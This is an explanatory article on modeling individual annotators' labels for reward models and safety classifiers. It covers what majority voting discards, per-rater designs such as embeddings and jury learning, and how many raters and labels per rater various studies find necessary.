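# The practical costs of modeling individual annotators for AI oversight

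## What is annotator-level modeling, and what data does it need?

Annotator-level modeling means training a machine-learning model to predict how each individual person would label an item. Ordinarily, a developer pays several people (annotators, or raters) to judge the same text, merges their judgments into one label by majority vote or averaging, and trains a model on the merged label. Annotator-level modeling skips the merging or postpones it until the model has made its predictions.

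The difference matters for AI oversight because developers use human judgments to train reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and safety classifiers, which screen prompts and responses for harmful content. If developers merge the judgments before training, neither tool can recover what the outvoted raters thought. Keeping the judgments separate takes more data than ordinary labeling, and more information about the raters.

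### Where human labels enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. Second, raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns from those picks to give any answer a numerical score. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

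The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training fits the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely, and the formula has no term for the rater. Raj (2026) also notes in *PEBS* that the standard objective drops the rater index, so it fits one average rater to people who use a rating scale in systematically different ways.

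Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting score gap between A and B is ln(60/40), about 0.41. If 90 had preferred A, the gap would be ln(90/10), about 2.20. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this effect, in which disagreement is reduced to a smaller margin between two responses. The gap is 0.41 whether the raters form two firm camps or are all mildly unsure.

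A safety classifier labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, and often names the category of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several, including Llama Guard, Meta's open-source classifier, which screens both user prompts and the assistant's responses. These classifiers learn from human labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a classifier for Polish, merges the labels from different raters by training on the percentage who put a text in each category. For evaluation, it counts a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters put it there. Training on percentages preserves more information than training on a majority vote, since a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split produce different targets, but it still discards which raters were in the minority.

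Developers now also use machine labels. For *DT-Guard* (2026), a language model labeled a corpus whose final size was about 812,000 samples. The developers then compared the model's safety labels with the original ones and had experts verify them. In such a pipeline, ordinary raters may influence the classifier only indirectly, through an earlier dataset in which someone else may already have merged their labels.

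### What a majority vote discards

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Of the five people who rated it, two chose "very toxic", one "moderately toxic", one "slightly toxic" and one "not at all toxic".

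On a scale from 0 to 4, those ratings are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The majority label depends on where toxicity starts. If it starts at "moderately", the cutoff Kumar and colleagues use in their statistical model, the tweet is toxic by 3 votes to 2. If it starts at "slightly", the margin is 4 to 1. If it starts at "very", the tweet is labeled non-toxic. Whichever cutoff the developer picks, the training set records only a single label for the tweet.

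A model that outputs a single number per comment cannot match every rater when raters disagree. The best single guess for the meme tweet is 2, which misses the five raters' scores by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.0. A better language model would not reduce this error, because it comes from differences among the raters.

The vote also cuts the link between this rating and the same person's other ratings, which is probably the more serious loss. The rater who answered 0 may have been careless or may almost never call an insult toxic. That person's other ratings could help show which, but only if the dataset keeps them linked. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that merging ratings can also produce inconsistent labels even when every rater is consistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different sets of raters, one mostly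 offended by the phrase and the other mostly not, the merged dataset labels it hateful in one post and harmless in the other.

Splits like these are common in toxicity data. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, only 15% of comments got the same rating from everyone who rated them, though the researchers had deliberately oversampled comments people tend to disagree about.

### How to build a model of each rater

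The most obvious design is a separate model for every rater. Davani and colleagues tried this on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social-media posts that a pool of 18 raters had marked as hate speech or not. It did badly. Training took 158 minutes, compared with 20.5 minutes for an ordinary model trained on merged labels, and each model learned from only one person's labels.

Their better design gives each rater an output layer on top of a shared encoder. The encoder, a language model named BERT, turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and each of the 18 small output layers converts those numbers into one rater's predicted label. Training sums the error only over labels that exist, so a rater's layer isn't updated on posts that rater never saw, but the encoder is updated on every rater's labels. Training took 22.3 minutes.

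To compare annotator-level modeling with the ordinary merged-label model, Davani and colleagues took a majority vote over the 18 predictions and checked it against the real majority label. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The shared-encoder design scored 59.5, the merged-label model 57.3 and the separate models 53.5. With a shared encoder, merging after prediction therefore beat merging before training, but by only about two points. The result was less clear on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts with 82 raters, where the shared-encoder design scored lower than the merged-label model on four of six emotions, though the ranges largely overlapped.

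Giving each rater a separate output layer scales poorly. For a yes/no label, each layer has 1,538 parameters (768 × 2 weights and two constants), which can be trained only on that rater's own labels. A rater who labeled 20 comments provides very little training data. Davani and colleagues themselves doubted that the design would be viable for crowdsourced datasets with thousands of raters.

One solution is to give each group of like-minded raters its own layer, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They cluster raters by how often each pair agrees on the items both have labeled. For example, they grouped eleven raters of Nigerian Pidgin text into three clusters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report better classification from clusters than from either majority voting or one model per rater. However, they scored the results against majority labels,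 so the gain does not measure how well the clusters predict the labels of a rater who disagrees with the majority.

Another approach represents each rater with an embedding, a learned list of numbers that the network receives along with the text. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) write such a model as p(y | h, e), the probability of label y given a text vector h and a rater vector e. All raters share the network that combines h and e, and only e is specific to each rater. According to the survey, this is why embeddings can handle thousands of raters who each gave few labels.

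In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a model that multiplies the rater's vector by a weight that depends on both that vector and the text's embedding, then adds the result to the embedding. They also tried a second vector, the average of learned vectors for the labels the rater gave to other items. The additions made the models less than 1% larger.

The results varied a great deal by dataset. In one GoEmotions configuration, accuracy on individual labels was 63.0% from the text alone and 70.0% with the rater embedding. On a hate-speech dataset with 819 raters, adding the embedding changed accuracy by about a point or less in most configurations, sometimes downward. Deng and colleagues also tried pasting the rater's ID into the text. In the same GoEmotions configuration, this lowered accuracy to 60.9%, so the ID helped only when the model had a suitable way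 to represent it.

For reward models there is a much lighter option. Raj leaves the reward model alone and fits two numbers per rater on top of it:

rater's score = α × (reward model's score) + β.

Here β measures how generously or harshly a person rates overall, and α measures how far they stretch or compress the scale. The method pulls both toward the average rater's values, and pulls harder when the person's own ratings give a less reliable estimate. On PRISM, a public RLHF dataset with stable rater IDs, this cut the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58% compared with using one correction for everybody. As long as α is positive, though, the formula cannot change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer, so it still mispredicts someone who prefers the other one.

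Some recent work models individual raters without any per-rater training. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm. They then put 100 of one person's ratings in a language model's input as examples and had it predict that person's other 50. With GPT-4.1, the average error was 0.196 on ratings rescaled to a 0 to 1 range. The error was 0.254 when the examples used the group's average ratings, hardly better than the 0.263 with no examples. This method therefore still needs labels from each person.

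### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of choosing whose predicted labels should count. A developer specifies a jury, say six women and six men, and the system fills the seats with modeled raters and combines their predicted labels into a verdict. To do this, the system must predict every rater's label for every new comment.

Gordon and colleagues used a toxicity dataset from Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 raters labeled 107,620 comments. Each comment received five labels, and most raters labeled 20 comments. The raters also answered questions about their gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and religion.

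The network borrows from recommender systems, the software that predicts how a viewer will like a film. Raters take the place of viewers and comments the place of films. A film service can usually lean on other people's ratings of the same film, whereas a classifier has to judge comments that nobody has rated. The text itself must therefore carry the information, and the network works from three ingredients:

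- a text embedding from BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets;
- an embedding for the individual rater;
- embeddings for the groups the rater belongs to.

The network joins them into one long vector. One part of it multiplies features together explicitly to capture combinations, such as a certain kind of comment with a certain kind of rater. Another part, an ordinary deep network, learns less regular patterns. The network then predicts the rating, from 0 to 4, that this rater would give this comment.

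The researchers first tuned BERTweet on a large existing toxicity dataset, then trained it together with the new parts for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet, which overfits quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes. The group embeddings pool data from everyone in a group, which helps when a single rater has given little data. The rater embedding captures how a person differs from their groups. At 32 numbers per rater, embeddings for all 17,280 raters take about 553,000 numbers, while a separate 1,538-number output layer for each rater would take 26.6 million.

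The main test used 5,000 comments, with 24,545 individual labels, that were not in the training data. It measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings on the 0–4 scale.

| Model | Information about the rater | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Merged-label model | none | 0.90 |
| Jury learning without rater IDs | groups only | 0.81 |
| Full jury learning | groups and rater ID | 0.61 |

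Group answers reduce the error by 0.09. Rater IDs, which let the model tell individuals apart, reduce it by another 0.20, about two-thirds of the total improvement. The comparison does not include a model with IDs but no group answers, so it is unclear how much group answers add once the model has IDs. The remaining error of 0.61 is more than half a step on a five-step scale, so these are rough predictions of a person's rating.

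Jury learning reduced error most for the groups that the merged-label model had predicted worst. Error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.87 to 0.60 for White raters. The full model also predicted average ratings more accurately, with an error of 0.27 on 550 comments that had ten ratings each, compared with 0.41 for the merged-label model. Gordon and colleagues explain that an average of only ten ratings depends heavily on who the raters are.

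### What the data must contain

Annotator-level modeling requires each annotator's individual labels, which are often missing. Davani and colleagues complained in 2021 that most datasets with several raters per item were released with only the majority label or a percentage. The situation has since improved. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) assembled 46 English datasets with individual labels and ran 15 prediction algorithms on them.

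The labels also need a persistent rater ID, a code that links everything one person labeled. The ID can be anonymous; Belay and colleagues used only anonymous ID numbers. If a person's ID changes between sessions, their labels are modeled as if they came from different people, with less data for each.

Each person has to label enough items. The algorithms that Lowmanstone and colleagues tested need at least one training label per rater and one per item, but a usable number depends on the design and on how rare the label of interest is. In GoEmotions, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and Davani and colleagues found that some had no positive examples of a given emotion, so an output layer trained on one of those raters' labels cannot learn when that person would choose that emotion.

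Overlap, meaning items that two raters have both labeled, also matters. Clustering by agreement depends on it directly, since agreement between two people can only be measured on items they share. The embedding models depend on it less because they can compare raters through similar texts. But when two people rate different comments differently, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the people or the comments.

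Juries composed by group also need each rater's answers to demographic questions. Gordon and colleagues suggest collecting them in a short survey when a person starts labeling. A jury specified by annotator IDs, or a model that only predicts individuals' labels, doesn't need these answers.

### Counting the labels

These needs compete, and simple arithmetic governs the competition. Picture a table with a row for every item and a column for every rater, and put a mark in a cell when that rater labeled that item. Let N be the number of items, K the raters per item, m the raters in the pool and n the labels per rater. Counting the marks row by row gives N × K. Counting them column by column gives m × n. They are the same marks, so

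N × K = m × n.

If the counts are uneven, the identity still holds with K and n as averages. No rater labels an item twice, so K cannot exceed m and n cannot exceed N. Fixing any three of the quantities sets the fourth:

| Fixed | What follows |
|---|---|
| 20 items, 3 raters per item, 12 raters | 20 × 3 / 12 = 5 labels per rater |
| 20 items, 3 raters per item, 10 labels per rater | 20 × 3 / 10 = 6 raters |
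| 20 items, 12 raters, 10 labels per rater | 12 × 10 / 20 = 6 raters per item |
| 3 raters per item, 12 raters, 10 labels per rater | 12 × 10 / 3 = 40 items |

The top row shows a project in which 12 raters give 5 labels each, for a total of 60. The other rows show ways to get 10 labels per rater. The developer can halve the pool and keep the total at 60, but this loses half the perspectives. Or the developer can keep all 12 raters and pay for 120 labels, using the extra labels for either more raters per item or more items.

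In PluriHarms, all 100 raters labeled all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 labels. In the jury learning data, each rater labeled only a tiny fraction of the comments. Five labels on each of 107,620 comments make 538,100 labels, or about 31 per rater, but most raters labeled only 20. If everyone had stopped at 20, there would be only 345,600 labels, so the published counts imply that a minority of raters supplied the other 192,500 or so. The average therefore overstates how much data there is on a typical rater.

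The identity also doesn't determine how many comments any two raters have in common. Suppose ten raters each label 20 of 40 comments, so that each comment gets five labels and the total is 200. The developer could give the first 20 comments to one group of five raters and the rest to the other five. Two raters in the same group would then share 20 comments, and two raters from different groups would share none. Random assignment would cost the same and give every pair about nine comments in common. Kumar and colleagues assigned comments in blocks, with the same five people rating the same 20 comments, so most pairs of raters in the data used for jury learning never judged the same comment.

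## How many labels must each rater give?

The identity N × K = m × n determines the tradeoff in asking each rater for more labels, but not how many labels are enough. Published answers range from one label per person to several hundred, largely because predicting a population's labels requires different data from predicting one particular person's.

### Labels per rater across whole datasets

Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024). They cut seven datasets with yes/no labels into smaller artificial datasets and trained models on each, for about 3,000 trials. In 1,260 of those trials, they held the raters fixed (everyone in the three smallest datasets, 14 or 50 people in the others) and raised the number of labels per rater in steps of 10%.

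Across trials, the number of labels per rater had a correlation of 0.47 with how much a rater-aware model improved on a text-only model, measured by F1 on individual labels. Labels per rater therefore account for roughly a fifth of the variation in improvement between trials (0.47² = 0.22). In a separate batch that also varied the number of raters, the correlation with improvement was 0.42 for labels per rater, 0.18 for dataset size and 0.16 for the number of raters. Those figures cover trials with 18 raters or fewer. With more than 18, none of the correlations was significant.

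On most of the datasets, the improvement leveled off after a couple of hundred labels per rater. Sarumi and colleagues read this number off a curve for each dataset, so it is only a rough guide.

The design also doesn't separate the effect of more labels per rater from the effect of more labels in total. Because the raters were fixed, a trial with 200 labels per rater had ten times as much data as one with 20. Comparing against a text-only model should remove some of this problem, but a rater-aware model may simply make better use of a bigger dataset.

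The relationship is loose in the results on the full datasets. The rater-aware model in these results is the simplest one Sarumi and colleagues tried, which appends a learned token for the rater to the text.

| Dataset and task | Raters | Average labels per rater | F1, text only | F1, with rater token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (who is at fault in a dispute) | 2,500 | 46.5 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
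| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| ArMIS (sexism in Arabic tweets) | 3 | 943 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 77.6 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 82 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Gab Hate Corpus (hate speech) | 18 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 76.5 |

Social Chemistry gained 5.2 points with fewer than 50 labels per person. GoEmotions gained 1.6 points with more than fifty times as many, and ArMIS gained 0.4. A developer therefore can't predict the benefit from the label count alone. The benefit presumably also depends on how much and how consistently the raters differ.

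### Comparing raters within a dataset

If labels per rater matter this much, people who label less should be harder to predict than their colleagues. Lowmanstone and colleagues expected exactly that when they ran their 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, and they did not find it. They fitted a regression of the form

error = a + 0.025 × D + 0.001 × S + c × T.

The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the squared range of the scale. Each combination of algorithm and dataset has its own constant a, so the regression compares raters only with others in the same dataset. D measures how often a rater's label differs from the labels others gave the same item. S is the share of items the rater did not label. T adjusts for how many of the rater's labels are in the test set. All three are in standard deviations within the dataset.

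The coefficient on disagreement has a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.033. The interval for missing labels runs from −0.001 to 0.003, so the effect isn't distinguishable from zero (p = 0.158). Even its upper bound is less than a fifth of the lower bound for disagreement.

On a five-step scale like the toxicity ratings, the squared range is 16, so one standard deviation more disagreement adds 0.4 to the squared error, while one standard deviation fewer labels adds 0.016. If a model's typical error were one step, the extra disagreement would raise it to about 1.18 steps, and the smaller number of labels would raise it to about 1.01.

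There are reasons to be cautious about the null result. The regression weights each rater by their number of test labels, and the test set holds only 5% of all labels. Someone with 20 labels has about one test label on average and gets little weight, so the result mostly describes people who labeled a lot. Many of them may already be past the point where Sarumi and colleagues saw the gains flatten. In HS-Brexit, all six raters labeled every tweet, so differences in S come from the random split and don't reflect effort. Three of the 15 algorithms are plain averages, and two of those ignore the rater's own labels, but dropping that family of algorithms did not change the result.

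The two studies vary different things, so they don't really conflict. Imagine two projects with 50 raters each. In the first, 49 raters give 500 labels each and one gives 50, for a total of 24,550. In the second, all 50 raters give 50 labels each, for a total of 2,500. Sarumi and colleagues compared projects that differ like these two, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared raters within a project like the first. In that project, the model's predictions for the rater with 50 labels benefit from what it has learned from the other 49 about the text and about common patterns of disagreement.

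A developer can therefore probably tolerate some raters who give few labels, but that doesn't mean every rater can give few. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest to people worried about privacy that withholding ratings is unlikely to make predictions about them much worse. This may be true for one person, but would probably stop being true if most people did it. The researchers also stress that their evidence is correlational, because they never removed a rater's labels to see what happened.

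### What more labels from the same people cannot fix

Both studies test models on raters who also appear in the training data. An AI developer usually wants a model that works for a wider population, and for that the number of raters matters more. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the trade-off.

Suppose a developer draws m raters at random from a population, collects n comparisons from each and measures a model's average loss on them. (Loss is a measure of prediction error, which the formula requires to lie between 0 and 1.) The average loss over the whole population will be somewhat different. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two is no larger than

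(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The terms work as follows:

- g sets the confidence level. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and g is about 3.69. Demanding more confidence makes the bound larger.
- W is the within-rater variance: how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. The formula divides it by n, so more labels per rater shrink it.
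- B is the between-rater variance: how much people's average losses differ from one another. Nothing divides it by n.
- m is the number of raters. As m grows the whole bound falls toward zero, at a rate of about 1/√m.

With m fixed, collecting more labels per rater shrinks W/n toward zero but doesn't change B, so the bound levels off above zero. Similarly, in an opinion poll, asking the same 100 people more questions tells the pollster more about those people but little more about the country.

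Take a budget of 10,000 labels, with W = 0.10, B = 0.02 and 95% confidence. These variances are made up for illustration. For 100 raters with 100 labels each, W/n + B is 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. The square root is then √(13.6 + 139.4), or about 12.4. Adding 3.69 and dividing by 300 gives 0.054. Other ways of spending about the same budget give:

| Raters | Labels per rater | W/n + B | Bound on the gap |
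|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| 333 | 30 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.0095 |

Keeping the 100 raters and collecting unlimited labels from them would only lower the bound from 0.054 to 0.053.

The variance of the average loss in the sample is (W/n + B)/m. For 100 raters with 100 labels each, this is 0.00021, the same as for 571 people who each gave one label. Unlimited labels from the same 100 raters would give the same variance as one label each from 600 people. Collecting the 10,000 labels from 2,000 people, with five labels each, would give the same variance as one label each from 6,000 people.

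For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest when each rater gives one label, but Barreto and colleagues point out that this may not be feasible. The formula does not include the cost of recruiting raters or the number of raters who judge the same item. The bound is also only an upper limit on the gap, which may be smaller.

This version of the bound applies to a model chosen before the developer sees the data. For a model trained on the same data, Barreto and colleagues derive a similar bound in which g also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. A rater-aware design allows more such models than an ordinary one, which generally increases the data needed. The added flexibility can improve the best achievable predictions enough to justify the extra data when people in the population disagree, but it cannot improve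 them when everyone agrees.

### Predicting one particular person

A dataset with one label from each of 10,000 people can reveal a lot about the population and almost nothing about any one of them. To predict a particular person's judgments, a model needs labels from that person. The design that Barreto and colleagues propose, a reward-feature model, keeps this number small. It scores a response for person h as

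score = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_d × φ_d.

The φ's are features of the response, which the model learns from everyone's comparisons. The w's are person h's weights, which measure how much that person likes or dislikes each feature. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights to that person's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression with d unknown numbers, where d was 32 in several of the tests.

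Even so, learning a rater's preferences takes more than a handful of comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, so N comparisons can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of people, as Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *FSPO*. Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters, and identifying one for certain generally takes at least 13 comparisons, even if each is perfectly informative. Most comparisons are less informative than that, because one response may be better by nearly anyone's standards, or two comparisons may test the same taste.

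In these experiments, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of a new rater's choices correctly after 10 comparisons. It adapted well after 30, and further comparisons improved it only a little. Unlike real people, the simulated raters never contradicted themselves, so real raters would probably need to make more than 30 comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training an ordinary reward model without rater IDs and then refitting only its last layer to each new person. This did no better than not adapting the model. The few dozen comparisons from a new person are therefore enough only if the developer has already learned suitable features from many other people's comparisons, labeled with rater IDs.

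### How many comparisons recent reward models use

Developers of personalized reward models, which score a response for a given person, often work with fewer comparisons than this. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 people, who each gave 8 comparisons when the population had two preference groups and 16 when it had four. Their method links people through the responses they liked or disliked, so it can relate two people who never judged the same response. With two groups, it correctly predicted which response a person preferred 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a single reward model shared by everyone. With four groups, the figures were 62.6% and 56.2%.

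Choi and colleagues conclude that eight comparisons are enough to place a new person. That is plausible for their data, which has four types of people, because two informative comparisons can in principle separate four groups. Eight may not be enough for real people, whose tastes don't fall into four types.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from real people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each person a weighted mix of two shared scoring functions. Training looks for starting weights that can be fitted to a new person with one small adjustment, based on a few comparisons. On PRISM they had 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, half of them for training. They also used a dataset of Reddit summaries in which 40 people each judged about 3,750 pairs. To imitate scarce data, they trained on only 100 or 150 pairs per person and adapted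 to new people with 50.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Reddit comparison with a method that also uses unlabeled responses. The method predicts which of these responses a given person would like, then trains on its confident predictions as if they were that person's labels. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy for one to four comparisons per person on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

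| Work | Data | Comparisons per person and result |
|---|---|---|
| *P-GenRM* | Chatbot Arena | 1: 59.8%; 2: 64.6%; 3: 72.7%; 4: 72.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | simulated readers of reviews | 4: 78.4%; 8: 80.4% (how often the personalized answer beat a standard one) |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100: 69.6%; 150: 69.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100: 70.7%; 150: 70.9% |

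The tasks differ, so the percentages can't be compared between rows, but within each row the last step adds little or nothing. But Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for new people rose steadily as those people supplied more examples, so the lack of improvement between 100 and 150 doesn't mean that ten would have been enough.

A flat curve can mean that a model has captured a person's tastes, or that the method has already learned the little it can. The small gains suggest the second. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3% and an ordinary reward model 64.4%. On the Reddit data with 100 pairs per person, the scores were 69.6% and 67.8%. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same Reddit data with the same number of pairs and got only 63.2% for the people in the training set, with a large spread between runs. How the baseline is trained can therefore affect accuracy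 more than personalization does.

The strongest evidence against easy personalization comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation, then deleted the deviation to see what it had contributed. They tested this on 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 pairs each. Deleting the personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

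They then adapted the model to 60 new people, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs from each. Adaptation never beat using the shared reward, and with 5 pairs it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the personal part fitted noise.

Eldagla and colleagues' method can detect some forms of personal preference. On artificial data with built-in preferences, using a person's own reward instead of someone else's raised accuracy by 40 percentage points. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with no more pairs per person. A lack of labels therefore can't fully explain the null result.

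People's real differences in these datasets may be weak or inconsistent, or the model's features may not contain them. Eldagla and colleagues used frozen features from a standard reward model, much like the less demanding method that failed for Barreto and colleagues. The planted preferences don't test the second explanation well, at least on PRISM, because the researchers injected the preference directly into those features. If the features are the problem, collecting 500 labels per person instead of 200 won't help.

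Eldagla and colleagues also report that a preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies of LoRe, a well-known personalization method. With corrected data, LoRe did worse on Community Alignment than the standard reward model it started from. Its accuracy was 99.5% on its training pairs but about 61% on new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training pairs.

Using the same labels better sometimes helps more than adding labels. Singh and colleagues had their model write a description of the person from eight comparisons, then use that description when answering. Its win rate on reviews rose from 80.4% to 92.3%, while going from four comparisons to eight had added two points. They trained on synthetic preferences because real ones are expensive to collect at scale. But they also tested the approach on general questions with 50 real people, who preferred the personalized answer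 to the standard one 68% of the time.

### Raters with minority views

All these figures are averages over raters, but annotator-level modeling is supposed to help people who differ from the average. In a regression, Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for raters who disagree with others, even after adjusting for how much they labeled. Part of the reason is that a model with limited data on a person relies on what it has learned from other raters, which works best for people who resemble them. But careless raters also disagree with others, and more labels won't make random answers predictable. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish careless raters from raters with unusual views.

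Overall accuracy can hide chance-level performance on the items where minority views matter. Choi and colleagues split their test pairs by whether the two groups agreed. The single shared reward model was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs but only 49.9% of the disputed ones. An existing personalized method scored 72.7% and 50.3%, so it had learned only what the groups had in common, despite having a person-specific component and eight comparisons from each person.

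Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst tenth of people on PRISM was about 38%, compared with 65% overall. But each person has few test comparisons, so some will score badly by luck. In the version of PRISM that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median was 15 test pairs per person. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone, the worst tenth would still score about 43% on 15 pairs, so much of the gap could be noise. A developer who wants to know whether a model fails particular people has to collect enough labels from them for testing as well as for training.

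Rare disagreements also raise the number of labels needed. Suppose a rater disagrees with the majority on one item in ten. Thirty randomly chosen items would contain about three disagreements, with a 4% chance of containing none, while two hundred would contain about 20. Sarumi and colleagues saw average gains flatten at a couple of hundred labels, but that may be too few for someone whose views differ only on an uncommon topic. Choosing items on which people tend to split, as Kumar and colleagues did for toxicity, would reveal the differences with fewer labels.

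Collecting many labels from each of a few raters can miss a minority group entirely. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 100 raters will include two of its members on average and has a 13% chance of including none. A sample of 2,000 raters will include about 40. With 10,000 labels in total, the group supplies about 200 on average in either sample, but in the smaller one those labels reflect the habits of about two people instead of 40.

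Five labels per person are too few to model any of those 40 people individually, so the model has to pool labels across people. One way is to cluster the raters, which Belay and colleagues recommend partly because some raters in their datasets labeled very few items while others labeled nearly all. But the model must use the same few labels to decide who belongs in each cluster. Someone with an unusual view and only five labels can easily end up in the majority's cluster, which brings back the problem that annotator-level modeling was meant to solve.

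A developer could compromise by collecting labels in two rounds. For a total of 10,000 labels, 1,600 people could each give five, and the 80 who disagreed most with the others could then each give 25 more. The second round would help to separate consistent dissenters from careless raters, whose disagreements would form no pattern. None of the studies above tested this design, and it works only if those 80 people are still available under the same IDs.

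## How many raters must judge each item?

Suppose 20% of a population would call a response unsafe. A panel of three people drawn at random from that population will include none of that 20% about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The chance falls to 33% with a panel of five and 11% with a panel of ten.

Even a panel that includes a dissenter gives only a rough estimate of the share of people who dissent. With three raters, the measured share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. If the true share is 20%, the standard error with K raters is √(0.2 × 0.8 / K), which is 23 percentage points for 3 raters, 13 for 10 and 4 for 100.

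With a fixed number of labels, having more raters judge each item means labeling fewer items. For example, 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 items once or 300 items ten times. Some researchers recommend the first and others the second. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they want the labels for testing or training models, and whether they care about the majority's view or how opinion divides.

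### The case for one label per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, considered a developer who can collect a fixed number of labels and wants to know which of two yes/no classifiers is more accurate. They proved that, if the number of labels is large enough, the developer is most likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label per item. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item would give more reliable labels, but for only a third as many items.

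With a fixed number of labels, collecting one label per item measures a gap in accuracy more reliably than taking a majority of three on a third as many items. Suppose each label is correct with probability q and the true gap is ε. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap to (2q − 1) × ε on average, which is 0.5ε when q = 0.75. A majority of three is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 0.84, which raises the measured gap to 0.69ε, 1.375 times as large. But random error in the measured gap shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so cutting the items to a third makes the error √3, or about 1.73, times as large. Majority voting can't make up for this, because it enlarges the gap by a factor of at most 1.5.

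For example, suppose q = 0.75, a developer has 3,000 labels, and the two classifiers being compared are 80% and 85% accurate and make their mistakes independently. The developer picks the less accurate one about 0.5% of the time with single labels on 3,000 items, and about 2.2% of the time with majority votes on 1,000 items with three labels each.

The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no meaningful exception.

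The theorem assumes that every item has a correct label and that a rater gives it more often than not, so the correct label is in effect whatever most of the population would say. For the response that 20% of people call unsafe, the correct label is "safe", q is 0.8, and the 20% are wrong. A developer who wants to preserve the 20%'s judgment rejects the theorem's main assumption.

The other assumptions are less controversial. New items must cost little compared with labels, and label errors must not systematically favor the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels on a small sample first, to find out how and why people disagree. A comparison between two responses is also a yes/no label, so the theorem could apply to tests of reward models. It would apply only where it makes sense to say that one response is better.

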